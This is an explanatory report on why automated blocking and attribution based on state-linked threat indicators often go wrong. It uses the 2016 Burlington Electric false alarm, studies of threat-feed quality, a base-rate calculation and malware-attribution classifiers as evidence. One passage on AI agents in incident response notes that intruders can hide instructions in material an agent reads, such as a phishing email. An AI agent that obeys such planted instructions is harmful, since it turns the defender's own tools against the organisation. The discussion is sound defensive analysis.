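# Automated Response to State-Linked Cyber Threat Indicators Without Human Review, and the Risk of False Attribution

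## What a state-linked indicator is and what an automated response does

An indicator of compromise is a technical trace, such as an internet address, a domain name or the digital fingerprint of a file, that may show an intrusion into a computer system. Governments, security companies and researchers publish millions of these indicators and link some of them to a named state's hackers. Security software can monitor a network for these state-linked indicators and respond when it finds one, often within seconds and before anyone has looked at the evidence. The software may only log the match, or it may disconnect a computer or block an employee's account. In principle, it could also access machines in another country.

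Suppose a power company receives from its government a list of internet addresses that the government believes a foreign intelligence service uses. The list arrives as a file in a standard format, and the company's software loads it into the firewall, the device that checks traffic entering and leaving the network. Three weeks later, at night, a computer in the billing office connects to one of the addresses. The firewall finds the address on the list and logs a match. A second program reads the log entry and follows steps that the company's engineers set in advance. It alerts the staff on duty, blocks the address and isolates the computer, taking it offline before anyone looks at a screen.

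At that point the software has established only that a number in the traffic matches a number on a list, not why the computer made the connection. Malware may have made it, or an employee may have opened an ordinary web page on the same server. A Vermont utility had a match of this sort in December 2016, and the alarm proved false. The US standards institute NIST (2017) defines indicators as traces that "suggest" an attack is coming, under way or already over. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) write in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, a reference document for internet engineers, that a connection to a server hackers are known to use "may indicate a problem but does not guarantee it". The hackers may have broken into somebody else's server, which still serves its ordinary users.

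### Addresses change quickly, habits slowly

The power company's list closely resembles the one in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). In April 2026, the FBI and six other US agencies issued this warning about attacks on the small industrial computers that run equipment at water, energy and local government sites. They updated it on July 22. The agencies list 21 addresses, with the first and last month in which the hackers used each one, and supply them as files that software can load directly. The hackers last used 15 of the addresses before July. They worked from leased servers, so a different customer may well hold some of those addresses now. The agencies offer the list mainly for searching old logs. They recommend that organisations investigate or vet the addresses before blocking them, a step that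 a company skips if it feeds the list straight into a blocking rule, as the invented one did.

Security analysts often rank indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change, using a scheme called the Pyramid of Pain. File fingerprints are at the bottom, because a trivial edit to the file produces a new one. Addresses and domain names come next. To change them, the attacker has to rent another server, which takes an afternoon, or register another name, and perhaps adjust some code. At the top are tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the attacker's habits and methods, because changing them means planning a new kind of attack. Paine and colleagues describe the TTPs of APT33, a group that the security industry considers state-sponsored. The group typically sends a few chosen people a document that imitates a legitimate publication, then moves from the first infected computer to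 others in search of administrators' passwords.

Indicators that stay useful longer are less precise. A file fingerprint almost never matches the wrong file, but an attacker's habits can resemble the work of an honest administrator. The problem is worse with state hackers. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research arm, describes intruders who log in with stolen passwords and use the administrative tools already on the machine, so security software registers a routine task. Addresses fall in between, and they are becoming less precise as cloud services and private networks put more users behind each one.

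*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) recommends that publishers give context for each indicator by noting its intended use and how to interpret it, and that they retract indicators that turn out to be wrong. But there are far more indicators than people can read. In January 2023 a single open exchange, AlienVault, held about 5.4 million IPv4 addresses and nearly 65 million domain names, compared with 631 entries for groups. Paine and colleagues conclude that handling indicators by hand works only at small scale or for occasional cases. This is the plainest argument for automation, and it is strongest for the indicators that go out of date fastest.

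### Group names and the three levels of attribution

When analysts find the same malware, servers and habits in several intrusions, they treat the intrusions as the work of one group and give it a label. An advanced persistent threat (APT) group is a skilled, long-running set of intruders, often with ties to a state. The same group can have several labels. The FBI and its partners list eight other names for the Iranian group CyberAv3ngers, including Hydro Kitten, Storm-0784, Bauxite and UNC5691. A program that combines several lists can easily count one group as two. Agencies can also attribute an attack to hackers linked to a country without identifying the group. The FBI and its partners attribute the 2026 attacks to "Iranian-affiliated" hackers, and describe an earlier CyberAv3ngers campaign only as similar.

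Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an intrusion. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* divides it into three levels: the machine the attack came from, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. Analysts often cannot find out the person's real name, so at the second level they usually identify a group instead.

Lin's example shows how much the answer can differ between levels. An attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas, which is where an address match would lead. That computer belongs to an 84-year-old woman who knows nothing about the attack. The man controlling it is in Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, whose leader recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service and heard him complain about the San Francisco facility. One could make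 a case for blaming Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. Lin thinks more forensic work on the computers would not decide between them, because the choice also depends on law and policy.

Evidence from one level can still help with the next. In 2013 the security company Mandiant attributed seven years of intrusions by a group it called APT1 to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. It started from addresses in Shanghai and keyboards set to simplified Chinese. It then compared the industries under attack with China's economic plans, and the group's skills and location with those of the unit. Mandiant had high confidence in the result but acknowledged that a secret organisation just outside the unit's gates could have been doing the same work. A firewall matching an address can use almost none of that reasoning. At most, it has a label that somebody else attached to the address, perhaps months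 earlier.

### The range of responses

The table lists eight responses in rough order of reach. The last column shows whether each response depends on who is behind the activity or only on whether the activity is harmful.

| Response | What it affects | What has to be true | Does it depend on who did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the match | A log | Only that the match occurred | No |
| Alert staff | Their time and attention | The activity may be harmful | No |
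| Block an address | All traffic to and from it | The address is harmful now | No |
| Isolate a computer | One machine and its users | An intruder has a hold on it | No |
| Disable an account | Everything its owner can log in to | An intruder is using it | No |
| Report to government | The authorities' view of the threat | The activity is suspicious | No |
| Publicly name a state | Relations between governments | That state is responsible | Yes, at the level of the state |
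| Disrupt foreign systems | Machines that others own | The machine is a source of the attack | Yes: the machine in practice, and usually the state in law |

Blocking, isolating and disabling are forms of containment, meaning action on the defender's own systems. Disrupting foreign systems is an outward response, because it affects systems the defender does not own. Reporting an incident need not involve accusing anyone. The FBI and its partners ask for the time and place, the type of activity, the equipment, the number of people affected and a contact at the company, but not for a culprit. Cisco Talos likewise recommends that companies leave naming a state to governments, pass their technical evidence to national authorities, and proceed with containment whether or not anyone ever establishes who was responsible.

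Containment is therefore logically independent of attribution, but in practice the name on the list still influences what people do. Paine and colleagues note that a government department might choose to block everything related to a particular threat, however weak the individual indicator. Talos says early containment is almost always correct against criminals, but a state's hackers tend to keep several hidden ways into a network. Isolating one computer can alert them and prompt them to act before the defenders have found the rest. Talos therefore wants senior managers and lawyers to have a say in the timing, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that isolates a computer within seconds. If the label on the power company's list is right, it is a reason to be more careful with automatic isolation, though many engineers would probably take it as a reason to be less careful.

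Attribution matters more at every level when the response is outward. Software needs only an address to strike a machine, which in Lin's example would be the one in Arkansas. A state may want to justify the strike as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act in answer to another state's unlawful act. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* explains that the state must then also attribute the original attack to a state.

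### Fixed rules, trained detectors and AI agents

People call very different kinds of software "automated". Stroppa counts a capability as autonomous if it works without human intervention in real time, a definition that covers everything from a one-line rule to a program that adapts its own behaviour.

The invented power company uses fixed rules that trigger a specific action when a particular event occurs. The industry calls a set of these rules a playbook and the software that runs it a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) lists quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking passwords as examples of playbook actions. The directorate also warns that a badly configured platform may mistake normal behaviour for an incident and isolate the system concerned. An engineer can still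 find the fault afterwards, because the rule is written down and the same input always produces the same action.

A machine-learning detector works from patterns in past data. Microsoft sells one called automatic attack disruption. It combines signals from computers, accounts, email and other applications into a single incident, estimates which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them. Microsoft contrasts this with blocking on a single indicator. In the power company's case, such a detector would look for other signs of an attack around the billing computer before isolating it. Using its own data from customers' live systems, Microsoft reports that the precision of its containment actions, the share of positive judgements that are correct, is 99% or higher. This figure does not account for attacks that the detector missed.

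AI agents go further, because they choose their own steps. An engineer gives the agent a goal and access to tools, and a large language model works out what to do. At the power company, an agent could look up who rents the suspicious address, read the employee's recent email, isolate the computer and draft the report to the government, without anyone having specified that order. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. One reason it gives is that attackers can hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a phishing email. This risk applies directly to intrusion response, because an agent investigating an intrusion spends much of its time reading what the intruder left behind.

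### Review before, during and after an action

Human review, in the strict sense, means that a person confirms an action before the software takes it, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". A human "on the loop" supervises while the system runs and can step in. Review afterwards means that a person checks what the software did and reverses it if necessary. Writing a playbook is none of these, because the power company's engineers only approved a class of events in advance, and nobody reviewed the match that took the billing computer offline.

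*Enabling Automation in Security Operations* (Watson, 2021) proposes that software discard an item, act on it, or prepare a recommendation for an analyst, with the evidence and the code to carry it out. Software can block an indicator automatically if doing so is a low-regret action, one very unlikely to disrupt operations even if the intelligence is wrong. Watson would refer steps such as quarantining a device or resetting an administrator's password to an analyst, though she expects organisations to find conditions for automating more of them over time. By 2026 Microsoft's software was isolating devices and disabling accounts without prior approval. Microsoft relies instead on experts who monitor the system around the clock and on the customer's ability to undo every action. That is a reasonable substitute where actions are easy to undo. A technician can reconnect a billing computer, but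 a government cannot so easily retract a public accusation, and it may not be able to make amends for wrecking a server abroad.

### False match and false attribution

The night's events at the power company can lead to two errors. In a false match, harmless activity fits the indicator. For example, the employee may have opened a supplier's website that shares a server with the intelligence service's old address. In a false attribution, somebody names the wrong group or state, even though the intrusion may be real. Suppose the intelligence service gave up the server in the spring, a criminal gang rented it in the summer, and the gang's malware is now on the billing computer. Isolating the computer is then the right response, but blaming the foreign government is a false attribution.

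The two errors can also occur together, as when an official announces a foreign attack based on a visit to a supplier's website. But a low rate of one error is not evidence of a low rate of the other. Microsoft's 99% figure concerns whether an attacker really controlled the assets that its software acted to contain, and it would be the same even if every one of those attacks were attributed to the wrong country.

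## How a match to a state-linked indicator is made, and how often it is wrong

When investigators find a suspicious IP address on a hacked computer, they know which program connected to it, on which dates, and whether it received stolen files or sent commands. Another company's firewall often receives only the address, sometimes with the name of a country, and cannot recover the other details.

### From an investigation to a firewall

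When the investigators work for a government, officials make the first cuts before publication, removing whatever might reveal how their agency got the information. Robert M. Lee (2016), who worked in US intelligence before founding the industrial security company Dragos, writes that such releases almost always disappointed him because the best material had been removed.

Companies then republish the list. A threat feed is a subscription that delivers fresh indicators to customers' security devices, and an aggregator merges many feeds into one. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, studied a paid aggregator that drew on more than a hundred sources, and warn that merging can hide how the data was collected. Many entries in the feeds they examined were labelled only "malicious" or "suspicious". Others were labelled "scanner", which can mean a machine that looks for open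 connections on a network or one that probes for a known weakness. Common file formats for sharing indicators mostly standardise the layout of an entry and leave its meaning to the publisher.

Whether an address produces a match also depends on how long it stays on the blocklist. Some feeds only announce new addresses, so each subscriber decides when to remove old ones. Li and colleagues assumed 30 days, a common choice, while one of the feeds they studied kept its entries for 90 days. An address that the hackers abandoned six weeks ago could therefore set off an alarm at a company that keeps entries for 90 days but not at one that keeps them for 30.

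### Burlington Electric, December 2016

On December 29, 2016, the White House formally accused Russia of interfering in that year's US election. The same day, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI published a report on Grizzly Steppe, their name for hacking by Russia's civilian and military intelligence services. The agencies included a list of 876 internet addresses and recommended that network administrators check their systems for them.

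Burlington Electric Department, a city-owned utility in Vermont with about 20,000 customers, loaded the list and began scanning that night. The fullest account of what followed is Archer News' *The Vermont non-hack*, which draws on an interview with the utility's general manager, Neale Lunderville. On Friday morning, an employee opened a Yahoo email account on a company laptop. The laptop connected to an address on the list, and the monitoring system sent a warning. Staff immediately took the laptop off the network and called the federal authorities. It was an office machine with no link to the systems that run the grid.

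Within hours the news had leaked from the federal government to The Washington Post. That Friday the paper ran the headline "Russian hackers penetrated U.S. electricity grid through a utility in Vermont" (Fortune, 2016). The Post speculated that the Russians might have wanted to disrupt the utility or test whether they could get into the grid (quoted in Greentech Media).

The Post took three days to back away from its story. It first changed the headline, but in the version iMediaEthics quoted, it still reported that a "Russian operation" had hacked a Vermont utility. A day after publication, the editors added a note, which The Hill printed, withdrawing the claim about the grid but still describing the laptop as "hacked". On Monday night, Seven Days reported, the paper retreated further. By then federal investigators had evidence that the incident had no connection with any Russian effort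 against the utility, and they had seen traffic to the same address elsewhere in the country. They did find Neutrino, a toolkit that online criminals commonly use to deliver malware, on the laptop, but it did not appear to be connected with Grizzly Steppe. The laptop may therefore have had a real security problem, but not the one the Post had reported.

The software made the smallest mistake in this incident. It correctly detected that the laptop had contacted a listed address and sent a warning, which did not attribute the contact to any attacker. People then decided to disconnect the machine. The software did not check who owned the address, a check that would probably have identified Yahoo.

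People made the larger errors. Officials had listed an address that ordinary email users rely on as Russian intelligence infrastructure. Burlington Electric first announced that it had found malware, and only over the weekend revised this to suspicious traffic. Someone in the government mistook a report of a match for a report of a Russian intrusion and leaked it, and the newspaper published the story without confirming it with the utility.

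Lunderville told Archer News that the leak and the unconfirmed story were the root cause. Lee told the outlet that the utility had done everything it should have, and that the agencies should never have released the report in that state. They were explaining different events. The list explains the alert, because other companies that loaded it had similar alerts. Archer News' *Vermont utility likely not the only one to find "Russian hacking" clues* gives the number of US electricity providers as 3,306, and a Dragos analyst found it hard to believe that no other utility had seen such traffic. Only Burlington Electric's alert became a national story, which the leak explains.

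Full automation would not have prevented either mistake, and it could have made the first one worse. If a firewall had blocked every listed address, employees would have lost access to part of Yahoo's email service, and so would employees at every other organization that used the same rule.

### What specialists found wrong with the list

Lee published a detailed critique the day after the list came out. He accepted that Russia was behind the election hacking and praised the White House's response, but he questioned how useful the list was to the people who had to load it. The addresses had no dates, although addresses change hands constantly and are useful mainly for a particular time. Readers could not tell which entries came from secret government sources and which from private companies, or which group had used which address. The agencies' table of names for Russian hackers mixed groups,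 such as APT28, with pieces of malware and with "Powershell Backdoor", a general type of tool. The spreadsheet also covered about 30 malicious files, all but two without the context a defender would need to investigate them.

He estimated that at least 30% of the addresses were mostly useless, because they belonged to rented servers, proxies and Tor exits. Tor is a volunteer-run network that hides its users' addresses by passing each web request through several machines, so that the site at the other end sees only the address of the last one, the exit. Russian hackers may well have used Tor, but it had more than 1.5 million daily users at the time.

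The Intercept's *The U.S. Government Thinks Thousands of Russian Hackers Are Reading My Blog* (2017) checked the government's list of addresses against the logs of the writer's personal blog and found more than 80,000 requests from listed addresses over 14 months. One was the writer's own download of a test file over Tor. The writer then compared the government's list with lists of Tor exits from an internet archive, going back to September 2014, and found 367 addresses in common, or 42% of the government's list. Better records from the Tor Project raised the count to 426, or 49%.

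The Associated Press reported a lower figure, nearly a quarter. The Intercept counted any address that had been part of Tor at some point in recent years, even if the hackers used it at another time and for another purpose. Because the agencies gave no dates, outsiders could not tell whether an address was part of Tor when the hackers used it.

*Cyber experts report 'chasing ghosts' after US warning* (Abdollah, 2017) quotes Lee as saying that every Dragos customer who ran the listed indicators got alerts "and all the alerts were bad". About a dozen had called him. A client of another firm, Rendition Infosec, traced its match to a Microsoft server that collects crash reports. These accounts come from security firms with worried customers and include no totals, so they show that false matches were common but do not give a rate.

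Researchers at the security company NetWitness added the government's addresses to the feed that their customers' devices use. They then published a list of the entries they expected to produce false matches: four belonged to Yahoo, two each to Google and Microsoft, one to Twitter, and more than a hundred were Tor exits. They left these entries in the feed because they did not want to alter somebody else's information and lose context that might be useful. An analyst who had read the list would know to doubt a Yahoo match, but a blocking rule that used only the feed would treat it like any other match.

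A Homeland Security official told Abdollah that the list included addresses with legitimate traffic, and that the department had advised companies to investigate further because skilled hackers hide among ordinary users. This defence is reasonable if a person is searching old logs, but weak if software is acting on the list. The White House had encouraged that automated use by promising, in Lee's summary, that the report would help defenders "identify and block" Russian malware. Six weeks later, DHS's *Enhanced Analysis of GRIZZLY STEPPE Activity* (2017) stated more explicitly that most Tor traffic has nothing to do with Grizzly Steppe, and that a Tor address in a log means only that an administrator should review the traffic. It also supplied detection rules for specific malware, but cautioned that these could still produce false matches and should never be the sole basis for attribution.

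### Old addresses and shared addresses

Better editing would have kept Yahoo off the list, but it would not have solved two problems that affect almost any list of addresses. Hackers stop using addresses after a while, and they share addresses with others.

Mandiant published more than 3,000 indicators for APT1, and they soon went out of date. *Adversary Brains* (2026), which proposes that software recognise groups by stable patterns in their behaviour, uses them as an example. Its method gives very little weight to links through those addresses and files because the group could replace its servers within months, and the paper calls what remains "a cloud of dead indicators". The paper also describes Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government links to China, as built to be featureless. Volt Typhoon uses tools already on the victim's machines and relays its traffic, so an address match leads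 to the relay rather than the group.

File fingerprints stay accurate longer, since a malicious file does not turn harmless later, but people can still list the wrong file. Li and colleagues found fingerprints of Microsoft Office programs and the Windows calculator in some feeds. They suspect that malware had injected itself into these programs while they were running, and that users then reported the programs. Such entries made up less than 1% of every feed.

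Address sharing is a growing problem because IPv4, the older internet numbering system, has run out of free addresses, so providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one. In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) looked for such addresses in the logs of a company that delivers web content from more than 350,000 servers worldwide. They used traffic patterns to find them, since one household's use is erratic but the combined use of many households rises and falls smoothly over the day. When they combined traffic from addresses with a single known subscriber each, the pattern became reliably smooth at about 75 addresses.

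In a week of July 2025, only 1–3% of active IPv4 addresses were massively shared by this measure, but they produced between 25% and 54% of IPv4 traffic, depending on the country. About 82% of the shared traffic came from ordinary internet providers and 14% from cloud companies, the latter largely because of proxy services. The share of traffic from massively shared addresses rose steadily between January 2024 and October 2025. If a company blocks a shared address because a hacker used it to log in, it may also lock out customers or staff who use the same provider.

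These figures concern the addresses that people connect from, but websites share addresses too. Content delivery networks are companies whose machines serve pages for hundreds of thousands of websites, including some run by criminals. One paid malware feed in Li and colleagues' study contained 3,489 addresses belonging to such networks, about 1.6% of the entries added during the study. Because each of those addresses may serve many sites that employees visit every day, they can easily produce more than 1.6% of the matches.

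### What studies of threat feeds have measured

Li and colleagues collected data from 47 address feeds and 8 feeds of file fingerprints, mostly between December 2017 and July 2018. Nobody has a complete list of what is malicious, so to measure errors they built a list of addresses that plainly should not be in a feed, or that would cause serious disruption if a company blocked them, and counted how many appeared in the feeds. The result is a minimum, because the count would miss an ordinary small business listed by mistake.

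Twenty-one of the 47 feeds contained addresses belonging to the most popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. Thirty-three had at least one address that was unreachable over the internet in the week before it was listed, and in 13 feeds such addresses made up more than 1% of entries. In one spam feed the share was 79%, though the publisher may have included them deliberately, as some spam lists do. Twelve feeds contained addresses reserved for private networks or testing, which a basic check would have caught. Larger feeds were not consistently better or worse than smaller ones.

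The feeds also missed most scanning machines. Li and colleagues compared the nine feeds that list these scanners with a "telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses where almost any incoming traffic is suspicious. Over three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanners, and all the feeds together contained fewer than 2% of them. For most feeds, the typical delay between a scanner's first appearance in the telescope and its listing was one to three days, but for one feed it was almost nine days.

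The feeds overlapped very little. In four of the six categories of address, including malware servers, more than 97% of entries appeared in only one feed. The results were much the same in data from 2016.

Most of those feeds were free or cheap. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether expensive ones, which cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, track state hackers better. Vendors forbid customers to share their data, so one of the researchers worked as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two market leaders. The team compared the indicators that each vendor had published between 2013 and 2018 for 22 hacking groups that both claimed to track.

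On average, both vendors listed 2.8% of addresses, 4.0% of domain names and 2.5% of file fingerprints. The highest overlap for any group was 21%, for addresses. When both vendors listed an indicator, the second usually did so more than a month after the first, although this is based on only 44 cases. The researchers counted generously, treating an indicator as valid for 360 days. They could match only about 30% of indicators to a group on their common list of names, partly because the vendors named no group for 40% of indicators.

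Accurate feeds can still have low overlap, because each may list only a small share of a very large number of indicators. *TIBlender* (2026), a system that builds threat reports from social media posts, offers some evidence that low overlap need not mean error. Two security engineers checked 1,000 of its reports by hand, half of them with indicators that also appeared in public feeds and half without. About 4.0% of the reports absent from feeds contained at least one indicator that no post or outside tool supported, compared with 3.6% of the others. Absence from other feeds was therefore a poor sign of error, at least for reports of this kind.

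Low overlap bears more directly on coverage. If two feeds have almost nothing in common, a customer who buys the second gets almost entirely new indicators, though they may not be good ones. Low overlap between paid feeds therefore seems more likely to mean that such feeds would add a lot of coverage. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites Bouwman and colleagues' figures as a sign that paid feeds would add little, but it examined free sources and had no access to the expensive feeds.

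Two threat lists can flag very different names on the same network. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) compared three free lists of dangerous domain names with a week of lookups on a US network for universities, schools and similar institutions. Of the 1.79 million different names users looked up, one list matched 2,907, another 236 and the third 27, and no name was on all three. In one case, a curator blocked a popular name that the curator of another list had deliberately left open. The researchers could seldom find out why a name was on a list, and they expect AI-driven selection to add to the confusion.

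Customers mostly manage without such measurements. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds and found that they judged the feeds by experience and by how much time the feeds took up. The head of security operations at an internet provider said one commercial source had negative value because its alarms were mostly false. The interviewees generally preferred small, carefully selected feeds and worried much less about what these might miss. That preference suits automatic blocking, where a false match does more harm than when an analyst is looking for leads.

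None of these studies measured what share of the matches on a working network were false, which an engineer would want to know before letting software act on them. That share depends on the network and the list, and especially on how rare attacks are.

### Why a good list can still produce mostly false matches

In an example with invented numbers, a company's network makes 10 million connections a day, 5 of which are hostile. Its indicator list is excellent, matching 99% of hostile connections and only 0.01%, or one in 10,000, of harmless ones.

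On an average day the software finds 5 × 0.99 = 4.95 of the hostile connections. It also matches 0.01% of the 9,999,995 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. The precision is therefore:

4.95 ÷ (4.95 + 1,000) ≈ 0.5%

About 199 out of 200 matches are false, even though the list wrongly matches only one in 10,000 harmless connections. Hostile connections are so rare that even this small error rate produces far more false matches than true ones, which statisticians call the base-rate effect. For half of the matches to be true, the list could match only about one harmless connection in 2 million. A single analyst checking all of the day's matches in an eight-hour shift would have less than 30 seconds for each.

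A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the list, meaning that harmless connections that match the list are no more likely to trigger it than other harmless connections, and the same holds among hostile ones. Suppose software on the computer looks for programs that try to read saved passwords, and raises an alarm for 90% of hostile connections and 1% of harmless ones. This is a much cruder test than the list, but requiring both signals cuts the false matches from 1,000 to 10 and loses only about one true match every two days.

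| What the software requires | Hostile connections found per day | Harmless connections flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A match on the list | 4.95 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| The match and one independent signal | 4.46 | 10 | 31% |
| The match and two independent signals | 4.01 | 0.1 | 98% |
| The match and a second list copied from the first | 4.95 | 1,000 | 0.5% |

The same calculation in odds shows why the copied list adds nothing. Before any evidence, the odds that a connection is hostile are about 1 to 2 million. A match multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900, bringing them to about 1 to 200. The alarm on the computer multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90, bringing them to roughly 1 to 2. A copied list matches every connection that the original matched, harmless or hostile, so it multiplies the odds by one. Even if the second list copied only half its entries and judged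 the rest independently, as accurately as the alarm does, about 500 false matches would remain and precision would still be below 1%.

It is hard to tell from outside whether one threat feed has copied another. In Li and colleagues' data, 93% of the addresses in one feed of password-guessing machines also appeared in a larger feed, which had listed most of the shared ones first. The researchers could not tell whether either feed had copied the other, since two observers of the same noisy attackers would also produce similar lists. Bouwman and colleagues deliberately included free feeds that other publishers often reuse, and two of these had around 80% of their addresses in common. In January 2017 a company could have loaded the government's spreadsheet and also subscribed to NetWitness's feed. Two products would then have flagged the same Yahoo server because of a single government mistake.

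Signals with separate authors can also be wrong for the same reason. A list of addresses and a list of domain names may both flag a supplier's harmless website because it shares a server with a criminal's. Hackers can also plant a false trail that several detectors pick up. To judge whether two signals are independent, software needs to know where each came from, but publishers and aggregators often drop that information.

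The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it spreads false matches evenly when many of them can come from a few bad entries. At a company whose employees check their personal email, one Yahoo address could cause hundreds of false matches in a morning. Deleting that address would remove them all, so it is worth filtering a list before blocking. Clustering also means that a feed that has produced few false matches for months can produce thousands overnight after a single careless update.

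In another respect, the example understates how often matches are wrong, because it counts a match as true if the connection was hostile, even if the list names the wrong state.

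## How software attributes an intrusion to a state, and how accurate it is

When security software links an intrusion to a state, it usually copies a label that somebody else attached to an indicator. Some newer programs try to identify the culprit themselves. Malware classifiers compare a malicious file with files that analysts have linked to known groups. Language models process a description of an attack and propose a group, usually with a written explanation. Both learn from human attributions, so their accuracy depends partly on how people make those attributions.

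### How analysts arrive at a name

Analysts usually begin with a cluster of similar intrusions, not a suspect, and ask whether the same people could be behind them all. Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes how analysts at the security company Trend Micro do this. They sort the evidence under the four headings of the Diamond Model: adversary, capabilities, infrastructure and victims. They look for links under several headings because any group can rent a server that another group has used, or buy the same malware.

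The company gives each type of evidence a fixed grade. A letter from A to F rates the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 to 6 rates how credibly the evidence points to the group. Custom-made malware gets A2, near the top of both scales. A single IPv4 address gets D4, meaning "not usually reliable" and "doubtful". By this standard, the match that took the invented power company's billing computer offline would be weak evidence.

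The analysts then build the strongest rival explanation they can, for instance that another group bought the malware. If the evidence cannot rule out that explanation, they do not raise their confidence. In the meantime, they give the cluster a temporary label such as SHADOW-EARTH-007, in which "Earth" stands for espionage. A review board must approve any permanent name.

Fixed grades help two analysts with the same evidence reach the same answer, but their agreement doesn't prove the answer is right. Hilt gives no error rate, and one would be hard to produce because governments rarely admit to hacking, so attributions can seldom be confirmed.

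Analysts usually state a confidence level instead, such as low, moderate or high. In US intelligence practice, this level describes the quality of the sources and reasoning, and analysts state the probability of the conclusion separately. A program therefore cannot convert "high confidence" into 95%. Numerical ratings can also mislead. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) quotes a policy expert who said that most rating schemes give "a false sense of precision" when they rest on a single analyst's opinion.

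Tying a group to a government usually takes more than files and server records. Cisco Talos argues that companies should leave naming a state to governments because security teams lack the necessary intelligence resources. An intelligence agency may intercept messages between hackers and their superiors, recruit someone inside the unit, or break into the hackers' own computers. In the APT1 case, an intercepted order might have ruled out the possibility that a second secret organisation was responsible, which Mandiant could not do.

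A defender's software has none of this material. It may receive the government's conclusion but cannot check whether that conclusion is based on an intercepted order or a shared server.

### Classifiers that must answer and classifiers that can abstain

A malware classifier has a stronger basis for attribution than an address match because malware writers tend to reuse code and leave similar text in their files. Developers train the classifier on files already labeled by group, and it assigns each new file to the group whose files it most resembles.

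Most such systems are closed-set classifiers, which have to pick one of the groups they trained on, so they always misattribute files from any other group. A system that can abstain may leave those files unattributed. Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026) built one that can abstain in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*. They compared it with 17 earlier approaches and found that only one had been tested on groups missing from its training data.

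The study used about 3,600 malicious files from 12 groups. The number of files per group varied widely, with 32 from APT19 and 961 from the Gorgon Group. The researchers extracted features without running the files, relying mainly on the text inside them, then trained on 80% of the files and tested on the rest. Their best closed-set classifier, which served as the baseline, reached 91% precision and outperformed earlier published systems on the same files.

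Williams and colleagues then trained two small classifiers for each group to detect only whether a file belongs to that group. They tuned one to avoid wrong acceptances, even if it missed some of the group's files, and the other to balance the two kinds of error. They ranked the classifiers by training performance and number of training files. The system runs a new file through the classifiers in that order and attributes it to the group of the first one that accepts it. If none accepts it, the system abstains. They decided against using the highest score because a badly tuned classifier for a small group could give every file a high score and override better classifiers.

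The strict version uses only the classifiers tuned to avoid wrong acceptances. It made 87% fewer wrong attributions than the baseline and 14% fewer correct ones, and it named a group for 79% of the files. A more permissive version, which adds the balanced classifiers, made 52% fewer wrong attributions and 3% fewer correct ones. The permissive version may well be better for an analyst looking for leads, but the strict one is preferable if a wrong name could trigger an action.

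All of those files came from groups in the training data. To test unfamiliar groups, Williams and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training data, retrained the system, and kept that group's files in the test. The baseline's precision fell from 91% to 78% on average. The permissive version abstained on 45% of the unfamiliar files and the strict version on 88%.

The worst case was the Gorgon Group. With that group removed from training, the baseline's precision fell to 54%, and it labelled many of the group's 193 test files as APT28 or APT29. MITRE, a US research organisation that keeps a public catalogue of hacking groups, describes the Gorgon Group as suspected to be based in Pakistan, and APT28 and APT29 as suspected to be based in Russia. A program that looked up the country from the group's name would therefore have blamed Russia for what may be Pakistani malware. The strict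 version's average abstention rate was 88%, but it abstained on only 53% of the Gorgon files and labelled many of the others APT28. The average therefore overstates the protection against false attribution when one group's files resemble another's.

### What abstaining on 94% of files means

For their hardest test, Williams and colleagues added a second collection, bringing the total to 72 groups. They trained the strict version on the 12 groups with the most files. The other 60 groups supplied 87% of the test files, and the system abstained on 94% of those files.

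For every 1,000 files in this test, 870 come from groups the system has never seen. It abstains on about 818 of them and gives the other 52 a name, which is always wrong. The remaining 130 files come from known groups. It names a group for 70% of these, or 91 files, and about 90 of those names are right. That makes 143 names in all:

90 ÷ (52 + 91) ≈ 63%

Williams and colleagues, however, report a precision of 92% for the same test, because they calculate precision separately for each known group and then weight each result by the number of test files that really came from that group. Wrong names concentrated on one small group hardly affect this average. Suppose all 52 wrong names fell on a group with 6% of the known files, and the system made no other mistakes. That group's precision would be around 10%, but the weighted average would still be about 95%. They also report a "selective accuracy"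 of 95%, which they define as the share of classifications that were correct. That figure roughly fits the counts if the 818 correct abstentions are included as correct answers.

Neither figure is wrong, and the weighted average allows a fair comparison with the baseline. But an engineer deciding whether to trust a name the software gives needs to know what share of all its names are correct. The next table shows that share for Williams and colleagues' three large tests, which used 12, 20 and 25 groups for training.

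| Share of files from unseen groups | Unseen-group files named, per 1,000 | Known-group files named, per 1,000 | Share of all names that are right | Reported precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 52 | 91 | 63% | 92% |
| 42% | 34 | 418 | 91% | 93% |
| 27% | 16 | 511 | 94% | 95% |

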